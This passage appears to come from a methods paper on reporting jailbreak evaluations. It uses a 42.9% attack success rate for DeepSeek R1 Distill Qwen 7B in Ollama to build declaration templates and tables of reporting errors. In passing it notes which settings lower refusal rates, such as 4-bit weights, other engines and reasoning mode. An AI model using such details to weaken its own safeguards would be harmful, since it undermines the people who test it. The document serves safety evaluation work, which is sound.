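In a jailbreak test, Pape and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 42.9% for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B in Ollama. The entries below declare that result, assuming the test used the same settings as the study's main experiments. Angle brackets mark values that the evaluators would copy from their own records.

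A minimum declaration could fit in a model card:

> On `<date>`, we tested DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B with 16-bit weights in Ollama 0.13.5. We used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty of 1.1, reasoning on, `<system prompt or "no system prompt">` and `<filters or "no filters">`. The model gave harmful answers to 42.9% of JailbreakBench prompts, as judged by GPT-4o mini. With the same weights, the rate in five other engines was between 47.1% and 51.8%. We have not tested other configurations.

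Each part prevents a particular mistake.

| If the declaration left out | A reader could make this mistake |
|---|---|
| The date | Assume that today's hosted version of GPT-4o mini would grade the answers the same way |
| The precision | Apply the result to a 4-bit copy that refuses less often |
| The engine and version | Expect 42.9% in vLLM, where the rate was 51.8% |
| The sampler settings | Turn off the penalty to improve the model's mathematics without knowing that the safety test had it on |
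| The reasoning mode | Compare the result with one measured with reasoning off, which can be far lower for this model |
| The system prompt | Expect the same refusals after removing safety instructions |
| The filters | Credit the model with refusals that came from a separate classifier |
| The test and judge | Compare the result with a score from easier prompts or a keyword search |
| The results in other engines | Treat 42.9% as a property of the weights |
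| The limit on what was tested | Assume that the claim covers every configuration |

An auditor trying to reproduce or challenge the result needs more. The complete declaration would contain everything above and the following fields.

| Field | Entry | Error that its absence permits |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | `<hash of the 16-bit GGUF file>` | Testing a different conversion of the same model |
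| Chat template | `<hash and values passed>`, applied outside Ollama | Using Ollama's own template and sending a different prompt |
| Input tokens | `<token numbers>`, including Ollama's extra beginning-of-text token | Blaming the model for an error in the input |
| Sampler settings | `<intended, sent and applied values>` | Overlooking the penalty that Ollama added |
| Length limits | 32,768 tokens for the answer, 34,816 in total | Counting an answer as safe because a lower limit cut it off |
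| Hardware and software | One NVIDIA H100, `<container hash>` | Mistaking a rounding difference for a change in the model |
| Optimisations | One request at a time, prefix caching on, `<cache precision>` | Applying the result to a server with a compressed cache |
| Runs | 12 seeds, `<result for each>` | Mistaking ordinary variation for an improvement |
| Failed requests | `<number, and how we counted them>` | Counting an error message as a refusal |
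| Test prompts | `<benchmark version and full prompts>` | Repeating the test with weaker attacks |
| Judge | `<version, full instructions, settings, rule for unreadable verdicts>` | Attributing a change in grading to the model |
| Individual results | `<every answer and its label>` | Missing that two configurations with the same average fail on different prompts |
| Choice of configuration | `<date we fixed it, and any others we tried>` | Accepting the most flattering of several results |
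| Expiry | `<changes that require a new test>` | Relying on the result after an engine update |
| Restricted items | `<what we withheld, and who has checked it>` | Assuming that someone independent has seen evidence that nobody has |

The minimum version would fit in a footnote to an EvalCard, and a CycloneDX file could hold most of the complete version. Evaluation software could fill in most of the complete version automatically, but the evaluators would have to write the entries on restricted items, expiry and the choice of configuration. They could give the attack prompts and harmful answers only to the auditor, as long as they disclosed this in the public version.

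If the evaluators had used a router, they would need to add the routing details. They probably couldn't fill in the engine, hardware or cache precision, and should enter "unknown" for these instead of deleting the rows.
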